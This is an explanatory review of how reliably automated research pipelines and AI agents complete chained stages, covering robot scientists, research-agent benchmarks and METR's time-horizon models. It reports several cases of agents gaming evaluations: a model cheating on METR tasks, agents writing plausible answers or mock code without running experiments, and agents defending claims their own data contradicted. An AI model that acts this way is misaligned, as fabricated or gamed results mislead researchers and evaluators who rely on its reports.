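# Chaining reliable automated steps into autonomous research pipelines

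## What a research pipeline is and what it means for one to be reliable

A research pipeline is a sequence of research stages in which each stage uses what earlier stages produced. For example, a biologist might film animals, extract their movements from the film and test whether a drug changed those movements. A chemist might mix samples, measure them and use the measurements to pick the next mixtures. Automated systems now do many of the single stages well, but people who work on these systems disagree about whether they can run the whole sequence with nobody checking the work between stages and still deliver a final result that others can rely on.

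Most of the newer systems are agents. An agent is a language model that can use tools to run code, open files, search the literature or send commands to an instrument. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and files and controls the order of work.

### A pipeline on a computer

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides a real analysis of fruit fly behaviour into seven stages. The question is whether disturbing particular neurons changes how a fly walks. The experimenters use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, on ten genetically distinct lines of flies and film the results.

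The first stage, body tracking, takes the video and returns a trajectory for each fly, which records the fly's identity and its position in every frame. Registration shifts and scales the trajectories into a common coordinate system and cleans up frames where the tracker lost a fly. A third stage computes movement features from the registered trajectories, and a classifier uses such features and human-labelled examples to determine whether each fly is walking forward in each frame. Keypoint tracking locates 21 points on each fly's body, including some on the legs. Gait segmentation then divides each leg's motion into swing, when the leg is in the air, and stance, when it touches the ground. The final stage tests statistically whether stances in each of the ten lines last longer or shorter than in the control flies.

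The trajectories, the features and the labels are intermediate outputs, which one stage produces and a later stage uses. A handoff is the passing of an output from one stage to the next. In the fly pipeline, the stages hand off their outputs as files. A trajectory file in which two flies have swapped identities has the same columns and length as a correct file, and the registration code will process it without an error message. A silent failure is a wrong output like this one, which triggers no error message and looks normal to the next stage. An inherited error is a mistake in a later stage caused by a silent failure.

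The fly pipeline starts with existing data and stops at a table of test results. The AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, also automates the steps before and after these for machine-learning research, where the experiments are computer programs. It generates ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and discards those too close to published work. It writes and runs the code, saves the measurements, plots them and keeps notes in the style of a laboratory journal. It then writes the manuscript from the notes and plots, and an automated reviewer scores the finished paper. A sentence in the paper's results section therefore depends on several handoffs, from plan to code, from code to saved numbers, and from those numbers through plots and notes to prose.

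### A pipeline in a laboratory

A self-driving laboratory is a research pipeline that runs in a loop. Software chooses the experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. Adam, a robot built at Aberystwyth University to study yeast, is an early example. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes Adam's steps.

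Adam's software searches its logical model of yeast metabolism for enzymes that yeast is known to have but that nobody has matched to a gene. For each one, it collects the genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, then looks for similar sequences in yeast. Each match gives a hypothesis that the yeast gene encodes the enzyme. The software then uses the hypothesis and the model to derive a testable prediction that a strain lacking the gene should grow differently when its food contains a certain compound.

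Planning code assigns strains and compounds to the small wells of plastic plates and sets the volumes for the liquid-handling machines. Robot arms carry the plates between those machines, the incubators and the optical readers. Over about four days, the readers record how cloudy each well becomes, as a proxy for growth. Other code smooths the growth curves, extracts quantities such as growth rate and lag time, and compares the altered strains with controls. The result of this comparison goes back into the model, and the next round can begin.

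Some of these handoffs involve physical objects. A plate can be placed incorrectly in a reader, and the next stage will still receive a number. Sparkes and colleagues conceded that people noticed such faults more easily than the robot did. The loop adds another risk, because a wrong conclusion that enters the model can also affect which experiments come next.

### From robot scientists to The AI Scientist

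In the 1960s, the program DENDRAL already reproduced one part of a scientist's reasoning by inferring chemical structures from mass spectra. Robot scientists later connected this kind of reasoning to laboratory equipment. The review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* dates the first description of the robot scientist Adam's closed-loop design to 2004 and the report of its discoveries to 2009. Its successor Eve, reported in 2015, used machine learning to choose which compounds to screen as possible drugs, instead of testing them all as a conventional screen would. Eve identified an anticancer compound with potential activity against malaria.

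*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that moved freely around the laboratory and ran 688 experiments over eight days in search of better catalysts for making hydrogen from water with light. A statistical search algorithm chose each batch of experiments, and the best mixtures were six times as active as the starting ones.

The AI Scientist automated research through to the written paper. Lu and colleagues submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold. They withdrew it, as planned. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and the team's own reviewers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

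People picked out the most promising outputs at each stage, though they did not edit the manuscripts. One test for the final three was whether the code correctly implemented the proposed idea. Lu and colleagues reply that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers, along with others, at greater total cost. That is a fair answer about what the system can produce, but it does not explain how a reader without those people's help would have told the sound papers from the rest.

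In their December 2026 review, *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues describe a field moving from isolated automated tasks to connected workflows, but they expect people to remain central to framing problems, exercising critical judgment and taking responsibility.

### Three meanings of "it works"

When people say that a pipeline works, they may mean that the run finished, that the result is correct, or that somebody has good grounds to know it is correct. A scientist needs those grounds before building on the result.

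Finishing is the easiest of these to automate, because a computer can detect a crash. One version of The AI Scientist marks an experiment as "non-buggy" when the code runs and a model that reads images finds no fault with the plots. A program can meet both conditions and still test something other than the idea in the plan. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea among the system's common failures. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field up to June 2026, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn of generated code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm.

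Correctness needs a standard, and for most research stages no answer key exists. Horstmann and colleagues used two rules. Where people had labelled the true answers, an agent's stage passed if its score came close enough to that of the scientist's own software:

score(agent) ≥ (1 − ε) × score(scientist)

Here ε is a tolerance that the team set separately for each stage with domain scientists, partly based on how sensitive later analyses were to errors. Where there were no labels, every output had to lie within ε of the scientist's output. "Correct" in this study therefore means roughly as good as an expert's work, which seems the right bar for a stage meant to replace the expert's software.

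A correct number can also come with a wrong explanation. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) argues this from a physics simulation in which coding agents reproduced the right observable but defended general claims that their own data contradicted. Whether such a run "produced the correct result" depends on whether the result is the number or the explanation for it.

Adam's record shows the difference between a conclusion being correct and there being good grounds for it. The robot tested 20 hypotheses about the genes behind 13 enzymes, and its experiments confirmed 12. Researchers then verified three of the 12 by hand and found evidence in the literature for six more. As of 2010, only the robot's own work supported the other three.

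One of Adam's conclusions was that the gene YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase. Adam ran growth tests with 11 compounds, and the results fitted the prediction. But the gene encodes part of a protein kinase, a type of enzyme that regulates other proteins, and this could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model did not include regulation by kinases, so the software could not generate that explanation. The robot had run the tests properly, and repeating them would not have exposed the problem. Sparkes and colleagues count the conclusion as incorrect, though they add that the gene may have both functions. In that case, Adam's conclusion would be correct but poorly supported.

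Good grounds for trusting a pipeline's results depend heavily on access to its intermediate outputs. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source AI scientist systems for four faults, including leakage of test data into training and selection of favourable results after the fact. Such faults were far easier to detect with access to the logs and code than from the finished paper. A pipeline can also include checkpoints, where a person or a machine checks an output before work continues.

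### Success once and success every time

Reliability is how often a system succeeds, and a system that succeeds in a demonstration may still fail often. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 323 tasks in simulated versions of a video game, a music service and a meeting application. The agent had to find information with the available tools and then change a database, and an attempt succeeded only if the database's final state exactly matched the right answer. Each agent tried every task three times, starting each time from a fresh copy of the database.

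Kimi-K3, the strongest model in the main July 2026 comparison, solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 58.8% all three times. Its average success rate over single attempts was 73.8%. It therefore never solved about 12% of the tasks, and on another 29% it succeeded in roughly half of its attempts.

Which figure matters depends on what the user can check. For someone who can recognise a correct answer and rerun the agent until one appears, it is 87.6%. For someone who runs the agent once and passes the output straight on, it is 73.8%. For a laboratory that needs the same job done properly all three times, it is 58.8%. Letting the agents write code to call the tools raised the best all-three score to 68.7%, achieved by Opus-4.8, but nearly a third of the tasks still failed at least once in three runs.

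These tasks are not research, so the percentages should not be applied to a research pipeline. As a rough comparison, 73% of agent-task pairs in the fly study got the same verdict in all three trials, while the E-Bench figures imply about 71% for Kimi-K3. Both numbers include consistent failures.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency p, they score its consistency on that task as (2p − 1)². The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. They also measure robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety, in the narrow sense of limits on the damage a failure does. Across 15 models released over 24 months, they found only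 small improvements in overall reliability despite larger gains in accuracy.

It seems reasonable to require that a research pipeline produce correct results on repeated runs, across the questions and data people will actually give it, and provide a usable warning when a result is doubtful.

### Stacked modules and multiplying errors

One can reasonably argue that good stages should make a good pipeline, because scientists already work this way. Horstmann and colleagues describe established tools for tracking or signal processing as trusted modules, which solve a specific problem well enough that the community builds on them and moves on to harder questions. Few biologists re-derive the tracking algorithm before they use its output. If an automated stage met the same standard, scientists could use it like any other tool. The standard does not require perfection, since Horstmann and colleagues,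 while preparing their tests, found bugs in scientists' reference code that had survived peer review.

One reason for pessimism about long pipelines is that small failure rates compound. If every step must succeed and steps fail independently, twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed in only about 36% of runs. Benjamin Burger, who built and programmed the mobile robotic chemist, said in Lab Online's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst* that for a robot to work alone over several days, "the failure rate for each task needs to be very low", but he added that once the robot is robust it makes far fewer mistakes than a person. Kong and colleagues describe a worse problem than independent failures, in which later stages amplify an early error because the outputs look plausible and carry no record of the evidence behind them.

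Both expectations depend on testable assumptions. Stacking assumes that a module behaves in the chain as it did when it was found to be reliable. That is plausible for a published tracking program, whose code is fixed and has a history of use, but less obviously true of an agent that writes a new tracker on each run. The arithmetic assumes that failures are independent and that no later stage detects or repairs an earlier mistake.

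### Stagewise and end-to-end runs

To test these assumptions, researchers need to compare the same stages under two conditions. In a stagewise run, each stage gets correct inputs from outside the system. This estimates the stage's conditional success rate, the chance that it is right if every earlier stage was right. In an end-to-end run, each stage works on the system's own earlier outputs, including any mistakes.

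Horstmann and colleagues ran their fly pipeline both stage by stage and end to end. In the stagewise runs, they set each of the seven stages as a separate task. In one kind of end-to-end run, the agent received the raw data and instructions for all seven stages. In the other, it received the raw data and only a description of the scientific goal, so it had to work out the stages itself.

A lower score in the end-to-end run can have different causes. The final statistical test might fail because the gait labels were wrong, or because an agent with seven jobs wrote a poorer test than it would have written with one. Horstmann and colleagues separated these causes by giving correct inputs to the last stage of the code an agent had written during an end-to-end run. If the stage then does better, the difference is due to errors inherited from earlier stages. If it still does worse than the version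 the agent wrote as a separate task, the agent did weaker work on that stage during the end-to-end run. With three trials for each agent and task, only large differences of either kind can be strong evidence.

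## How success rates multiply along a chain

Before calling an end-to-end score disappointing, one needs to know what score to expect if every stage works as well in the chain as it did alone. Suppose a pipeline has two stages. The first is right in 95% of runs, and the second is right in 95% of the runs in which the first was right. Both are then right in 95% of 95% of runs, or about 90%. Each further stage takes the same proportional cut, so for n stages that each succeed with probability p,

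P(every stage right) = pⁿ

Ten stages at 95% give about 60%. The inverse gives the success rate each stage needs if the whole chain is to reach a target R:

p = R^(1/n)

For a twelve-stage pipeline to succeed 90% of the time, each stage must succeed about 99.1% of the time. The stages' failure rates can add up to only about 10%, so each must average a little under 1%. A pipeline twice as long needs stages that fail about half as often for the same target. Modest improvements to every stage can greatly improve the whole pipeline. Raising the success rate of each of ten stages from 95% to 99% raises the overall rate from about 60% to about 90%.

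Engineers call this Lusser's law. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, trace it to the German V-1 missile. The first ten missiles reportedly all failed, exploding on the launching pad or coming down early in the English Channel, although the builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a consulting mathematician, worked out that if a system needs all of its components, its reliability is the product of theirs. Høyland and Rausand add that the law holds only "under special assumptions". The usual assumption is that components fail independently, which seems unlikely for research stages that all rely on the same language model.

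### Conditional rates make the rule exact

Independence is unnecessary, however, if one multiplies conditional success rates. Let A₁ be the event that stage 1 is right, A₂ the event that stage 2 is right, and so on. Then

P(every stage right) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given that". This follows from the definition of conditional probability and amounts to counting survivors. If tracking is right in 900 of 1,000 runs, the movement features are right in 855 of those 900, and the statistical test is right in 684 of those 855, then the three rates are 90%, 95% and 80%. Their product is 68.4%, which is exactly the share of runs that came through. The stages may share a weakness or have nothing in common, and the equation holds either way.

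When a system attempts a single task many times, its overall success rate can therefore differ from the product of its stages' success rates in only a few ways. The stages may perform differently inside the chain than when tested alone, for example because the agent does weaker work in a long run, or because its own outputs, though they pass as correct, are slightly harder to work with than the reference files. A later stage may repair an earlier error. The final result may also be correct despite a wrong step. For example, a classifier could mislabel some frames of fly video without changing the conclusion about any of the ten fly lines.

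Repairing an early error, or getting the right final result despite one, can only raise a chain's success rate. If a chain does worse on a task than the product of its stagewise success rates, by more than chance would explain, at least one stage must be doing worse inside the chain even when everything before it was right. Inherited errors cannot explain the shortfall, because the product already counts every run with an early error as a failure.

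### When only overall rates are available

Many published figures are unconditional, meaning they give the share of all runs in which a step was right, regardless of what happened before it. Multiplying these overall rates can count the same error several times. Suppose the first of five stages is right in 80% of runs, and each later stage is right exactly when its input is right. All five stages then have an overall rate of 80%. Multiplying the five rates gives 33%, but the chain succeeds in 80% of runs because only the first stage introduces errors.

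Without information about how the failures overlap, the overall rates p₁ to pₙ only confine the answer to a range:

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(every step right) ≤ min(pᵢ)

If each of five steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds between 75% and 95% of the time, depending on how the failures overlap. The rate is 75% if no two failures fall in the same run, because the five 5% losses add up, and 95% if all the failures fall in the same 5% of runs. If failures are independent, the rate is 77%, close to the minimum, because rare failures seldom coincide by chance. Multiplying the steps' overall success rates is therefore fairly pessimistic when those rates are high, and common causes or inherited errors will usually make the true rate higher. The range also widens quickly as the chain gets longer. For twenty steps at 95%, it runs from 0% to 95%, which provides hardly any information.

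### Tasks and steps of unequal difficulty

Applying the simple rule to a step rate averaged over tasks can underestimate success. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time on half of its tasks and 80% of the time on the other half. Its average step rate is 89.5%, so the rule predicts that it will complete 33% of ten-step tasks. It will actually complete about 90% of the easier half and 11% of the harder half, or 51% overall. In general, the average of pⁿ over a mixture of tasks is at least as large as the average p raised to the power n.

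The E-Bench results from Zheng and colleagues show how much multiplying an average success rate can underestimate the observed rate. Their three attempts at each task are repetitions rather than stages, but the arithmetic is the same. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 73.8% of single attempts. If that rate had applied to every task, it would have succeeded all three times on 40% of them, but it did so on 58.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 34.5% of single attempts, so the same calculation gives 4%, but the observed figure was 17.3%. The observed figures were higher because each model could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly at all.

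A pipeline tested over many tasks can have a higher success rate than the product of its stages' individual rates, even if no stage corrects earlier errors. When a late stage is tested separately, it runs on every task. In the chain, its success counts only on tasks where the earlier stages were right. These are likely to be the easier tasks, so the late stage is likely to succeed more often on them.

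By contrast, differences between the steps of one task make it succeed less often than the average step rate predicts. Ten steps at 90% give a 35% chance of completing the task. Nine steps at 99% and one at 9% also average 90%, but give only an 8% chance. Predictions from the average step rate can therefore be too low when the hard steps are concentrated in a few tasks, or too high when every task has the same hard step.

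### AstaBench

The best-known test of the rule on research tasks is *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It has more than 2,400 problems, most of which cover one kind of research work, such as finding papers or analysing a dataset. Two of its eleven benchmarks, E2E-Bench and E2E-Bench-Hard, require an agent to take a research idea in language processing through to working code and a written report. Each has 40 test tasks. For the harder set, a program searched highly cited papers for trends and generated ideas for experiments that would extend them. Human experts then fixed or discarded the infeasible ones but did not simplify the rest.

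Each task has a rubric of typically 10 to 15 items that a proper investigation would include, such as a dataset, a baseline, a particular measurement or a significance test. A language model reads the agent's report, code and output files and marks each item as met or not met. The ordinary score is the average share of items met. Bragg and colleagues also published the share of tasks on which an agent met every item. The table compares these results for two of Ai2's own research agents with the rule's prediction for a task of twelve items.

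| Agent and benchmark | Items met | Rule, twelve items | Tasks with every item met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asta Panda, E2E-Bench | 70.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Asta CodeScientist, E2E-Bench | 65.3% | 0.6% | 5% |
| Asta Panda, E2E-Bench-Hard | 68.2% | 1.0% | 3% |
| Asta CodeScientist, E2E-Bench-Hard | 64.5% | 0.5% | 3% |

Bragg and colleagues explain the low completion rates with the same arithmetic, in which ten steps at 70% give about 3%. That is the right order of magnitude, but the evidence is thin. A 3% completion rate on 40 tasks is a single task, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 13%. Across all four rows, the rule predicts between one and two complete tasks, and the agents completed four. We would expect an excess if some tasks are easier than others, but a difference of two or three tasks could easily be luck.

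Scores also depend on how the work is marked. Bragg and colleagues included an agent called Faker, which has a language model invent the report, code and results without doing any research. It met 25% of the items on the harder benchmark and 39% on the other, though it never completed a task. The average scores may therefore include some credit for plausible text. According to Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), Ai2 has re-scored the old entries with a newer marking model that is stricter about fabricated results and placeholder code, and Asta Panda's score fell from 68.2% to 56.5%.

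### Qiushi Engine

In September 2026, Li, Yang and colleagues reported a more informative test in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*. Their research system, built at Zhejiang University and run with a DeepSeek model, planned, wrote code, ran experiments, repaired what broke and checked its claims against its files. It took almost ten hours per task on average and, under the stricter marking, led the benchmark's leaderboard by 16 percentage points.

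The 40 rubrics contained 507 items, an average of 12.7 per task. Qiushi Engine met 416 of the items, or 82.1%, and met every item on four tasks, or 10%. Raising 82.1% to the power 12.7 gives 8.1%. Li and colleagues list the number of items in each task, which ranges from 8 to 17, and applying the rule task by task gives 8.8%, or 3.5 tasks out of 40. The rule also predicts that about nine tasks should have exactly one item missing, and eight did.

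The agreement is close, although four successes in 40 would fit a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 24%. The check also takes its item rate from the same runs whose completion rate it predicts, so it tests whether items failed independently of one another. By this check, the missing items were scattered across the tasks as they would be if they had.

The failures were not necessarily independent, because two opposing effects on the completion rate may have cancelled out. One task required GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, two older language models that the system could not access, and Li and colleagues attribute the loss of six of the task's thirteen items to this. Such clusters raise the completion rate for a given number of missed items, because fewer of the misses fall on other tasks. But Qiushi Engine also had recurring weaknesses. It lost credit for repeated runs or other statistical support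 on 16 of the 40 tasks, and a step that is weak in every task lowers the completion rate.

The rubric items also do not form a chain in the strict sense. The marking model assesses the finished package, so an item counts as met even if the system needed several repairs (discussed in "How chains recover from errors"). An item such as the significance test may also be missing because the dataset was missing. The 82.1% is therefore an overall rate that includes both repairs and inherited errors, and the exact form of the rule does not apply to it. The simple form still comes very close, but this is an empirical finding about one system on one benchmark.

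Li and colleagues compare their 10% with the 3% of Ai2's agents, but a different model marked the older agents, before the change to stricter marking. If the stricter marking would have removed some of the older agents' completions, the real gap is larger. In any case, multiplying the per-item success rates accounts for most of the improvement. At 12.7 items per task, going from 68% to 82% per item should raise full completion from under 1% to about 8%. A system that met 95% of items would complete about half of the tasks, so modest improvements to single steps could raise completion rates steeply.

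### EXP-Bench

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured fewer, larger parts. It took 461 experiments from 51 machine-learning papers and, for each one, gave an agent the research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. The agent had to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. A language model compared the design, code and conclusion with the original paper's, and a separate program tested whether the code ran.

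The coding agent OpenHands with OpenAI's o3-mini did best on full completion. It scored 18.4% for design, 20.3% for implementation, 15.0% for running code and 21.0% for conclusions. The product of these scores is 0.1%, which would be about half a task out of the 420 whose code the team ran. The agent got everything right in about two of those tasks, or 0.5%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the product of the design, implementation and conclusion scores is 0.75%, and the observed rate for getting all three right was 0.7%.

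These matches are less exact than they look because the design and implementation scores are average shares of criteria met. An agent that met half of the design criteria on every task would score 50% without ever producing a complete design. The scores therefore overstate the chance of getting a whole part right, and the product of the true chances should be smaller. Completion rates still reached or exceeded the product of the scores, which suggests that successes on the different parts were concentrated in the same tasks, probably the easier ones.

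Kon and colleagues also added their criteria one at a time. The average score across agents was 20.6% after a check for cheating and made-up data. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, to 0.4% when the implementation did too, and to 0.2% when the code also had to run. Dividing each figure by the one before gives conditional success rates of 18%, 11% and roughly 50%. So about half of the attempts that met every other criterion also had code that ran, though no agent's code ran in more than about a third of its tests overall. Overall rates are therefore a poor substitute for conditional ones, although the 50% is based on only a handful of attempts.

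The models date from early 2025 and had at most 40 minutes per task, so the low scores are out of date. But some part scores were inflated for a reason that may still apply. OpenHands agents often wrote plausible answers without running the experiment, and mock code can run without errors. Faking a part can raise an agent's score on that part, but it contributes nothing to a usable result.

### Is "every item met" a fair standard?

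A completion rate of 10% sounds poor for a system that does 82% of the work. Kon and colleagues defend partial scoring because it gives credit for partly correct answers, but whether a missing item matters depends on what it is.

Some gaps in the Qiushi Engine runs hardly affect the conclusion. In a study of hidden triggers planted in language models, the system met 16 of 17 items and missed only the requirement to vary the share of poisoned training data. Its report acknowledged that the attack had been too weak to show the expected effect, which a researcher could use. Another run lacked only a measurement of computing cost. Allowing one missing item per task raises the share of acceptable tasks from 10% to 30%, and allowing two raises it to 58%.

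The strict standard also magnifies marking errors. If the marking model wrongly rejected 2% of the items an agent had met, a flawless piece of work with 12.7 items would fail about 23% of the time. Li and colleagues describe a likely example of a wrong rejection. In one task description, a tool called FactCC was described as extracting facts from text, but the real tool judges whether a sentence is consistent with a document. Qiushi Engine detected the discrepancy and built something like the real tool, and the marking model counted the item as not met.

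Still, there are good reasons to be strict. According to Li and colleagues, human annotators had checked that each scored item was necessary for a valid investigation, and the rubrics list optional extras separately. Qiushi Engine most often missed the item for repeated runs, and a conclusion may depend entirely on those. In one task, an emotion classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.000 to 0.066 depending only on the random starting values, so a single run could have supported almost any comparison with a rival method.

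Qiushi Engine ran the repetitions in that task and reported the instability, and the task is one of its four perfect scores. But a classifier that never gets above 0.066 barely works, so an experiment built on it offers little evidence about the hypothesis. "Every item met" is too lenient in this respect, because the rubric covers whether the required work is there, and a complete set of steps can still fail to answer the question.

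It seems fairest to treat full completion as a demanding measure of whether all the work is there, and to judge separately whether the conclusion follows from that work. Completing 82% of the items may save weeks for a researcher who will read the output and fill the gaps. But if a pipeline passes its results on unread, it needs some way to identify the missing items. Qiushi Engine's own signals were little help in identifying them. It closed 37 of its 40 runs normally after its completion checks, but 34 of those 37 still lacked at least one required item.

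## Whether the failure rate stays constant as work gets longer

An agent's work often doesn't divide naturally into countable steps, so researchers also measure how its success rate changes with task length. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of work, given no failure so far. If it is constant, the product rule applies with minutes in place of steps, and results on one-hour tasks predict results on ten-hour tasks. Those predictions will be too optimistic if the hazard rate rises as the work goes on, and too pessimistic if it falls.

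### METR's time horizons

Most of the data come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa and colleagues (2025), introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that an agent completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human.

METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. It then runs an agent on each task several times, scores each attempt as a pass or fail, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon is not how long an agent can work alone.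 Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than the human experts.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. It reached about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, although *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long.

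Metavert also describes METR's June 2026 attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest evaluations, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that models did worse at work requiring judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

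### A half-life for AI agents

A 50% horizon does not by itself tell a laboratory how often an agent will succeed at a task half or twice as long. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed the simplest answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that the hazard rate is roughly constant, so that an agent's success rate declines with task length as a radioactive sample decays with time. The 50% horizon h is then the agent's half-life:

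S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t. Doubling the length squares the success rate.

The product rule gives the same curve if each minute's worth of work carries the same independent risk. A good fit to the data would also suggest that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

The constant-hazard model predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The model predicts 19 minutes for the latter, which is within the margin of error. Ord judged that its curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two.

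People's success rate fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. It was about 50% at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would put it at 6% by six hours and 0.4% by twelve, but it was still above 20% at twelve hours. (Ord's paper gives the twelve-hour prediction as 6.25%, which understates the gap.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that averaging over people of different ability might have produced the slower decline.

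### A hazard that falls with task length

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the curve along the time axis, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes. The hazard rate at length t is (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1). When k = 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rises when k is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1.

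Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. Ord summarises the values as about 0.6, although Hamilton's figures for the leading models range from 0.6 to 0.9. For people, k was about 0.37. At k = 0.6, the hazard falls by about 24% each time the task length doubles.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026 because, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He also notes that k has hardly changed as models improved. Newer models have a larger λ, so they can do longer tasks, but their success rate declines with length in much the same way.

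The table shows what this means for an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours, and for a person with the same horizon.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agent (k = 0.6) | Person (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a one-hour task | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Success on a four-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on a sixteen-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
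| Longest task at 99% success | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 0.15 seconds |

If k is 0.6, the constant-hazard model is too pessimistic about long tasks and too optimistic about short ones. The short ones matter more for a pipeline of many stages, because each stage needs a very high success rate. But the 99% horizon of 0.15 seconds in the last row extrapolates beyond METR's data, since the shortest tasks in the set take about a second.

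### Why the data cannot settle the extremes

METR's own curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is again the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. Its hazard also falls once tasks are long enough, so it agrees with the Weibull curve that success on very long tasks declines more slowly than a half-life would predict. The two curves nearly coincide in the middle but differ greatly at the ends. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is about one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. Applied to the example above, that ratio would turn 12 seconds into about four minutes, slightly longer than the constant-hazard figure.

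The logistic and Weibull curves fit the data about equally well. Hamilton found the logistic slightly better, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tested several curves on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The Weibull and most versions of the logistic did similarly well, and a logistic with the same steepness for every model did best.

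Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take far more tasks. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that each range of task lengths would need about 300 highly diverse tasks. Even then, an agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail only about three of them. The marking would also have to be nearly perfect. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

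A few unexpected failures on easy tasks can affect whether the failure rate looks constant. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it about a third. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, or roughly a quarter of the new 50% horizon. Much of this model's departure from a constant hazard therefore comes from failures on very short tasks.

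The data are also thin for long tasks. None in the set took more than 30 hours, and the long ones more often have estimated rather than measured lengths. METR found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Errors that large could distort k, which depends on the exact shape of the curve.

### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

A falling hazard in METR's data is not evidence that a run that has gone well for four hours is safer than one that has just begun. The data record whether an agent completed a task, not when it went wrong, and the curve compares different tasks, so results on thirty-minute tasks don't measure how agents perform in the first half-hour of an eight-hour task.

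Tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1.6 hours on half of its tasks and 14 hours on the other half. Its success rate is 50% at four hours and 35% at eight, the same as in the k = 0.6 column above. The overall hazard falls from about 0.24 per hour at the start to about 0.07 at eight hours, because by then the agent has failed nearly all of the hard tasks, leaving mostly easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

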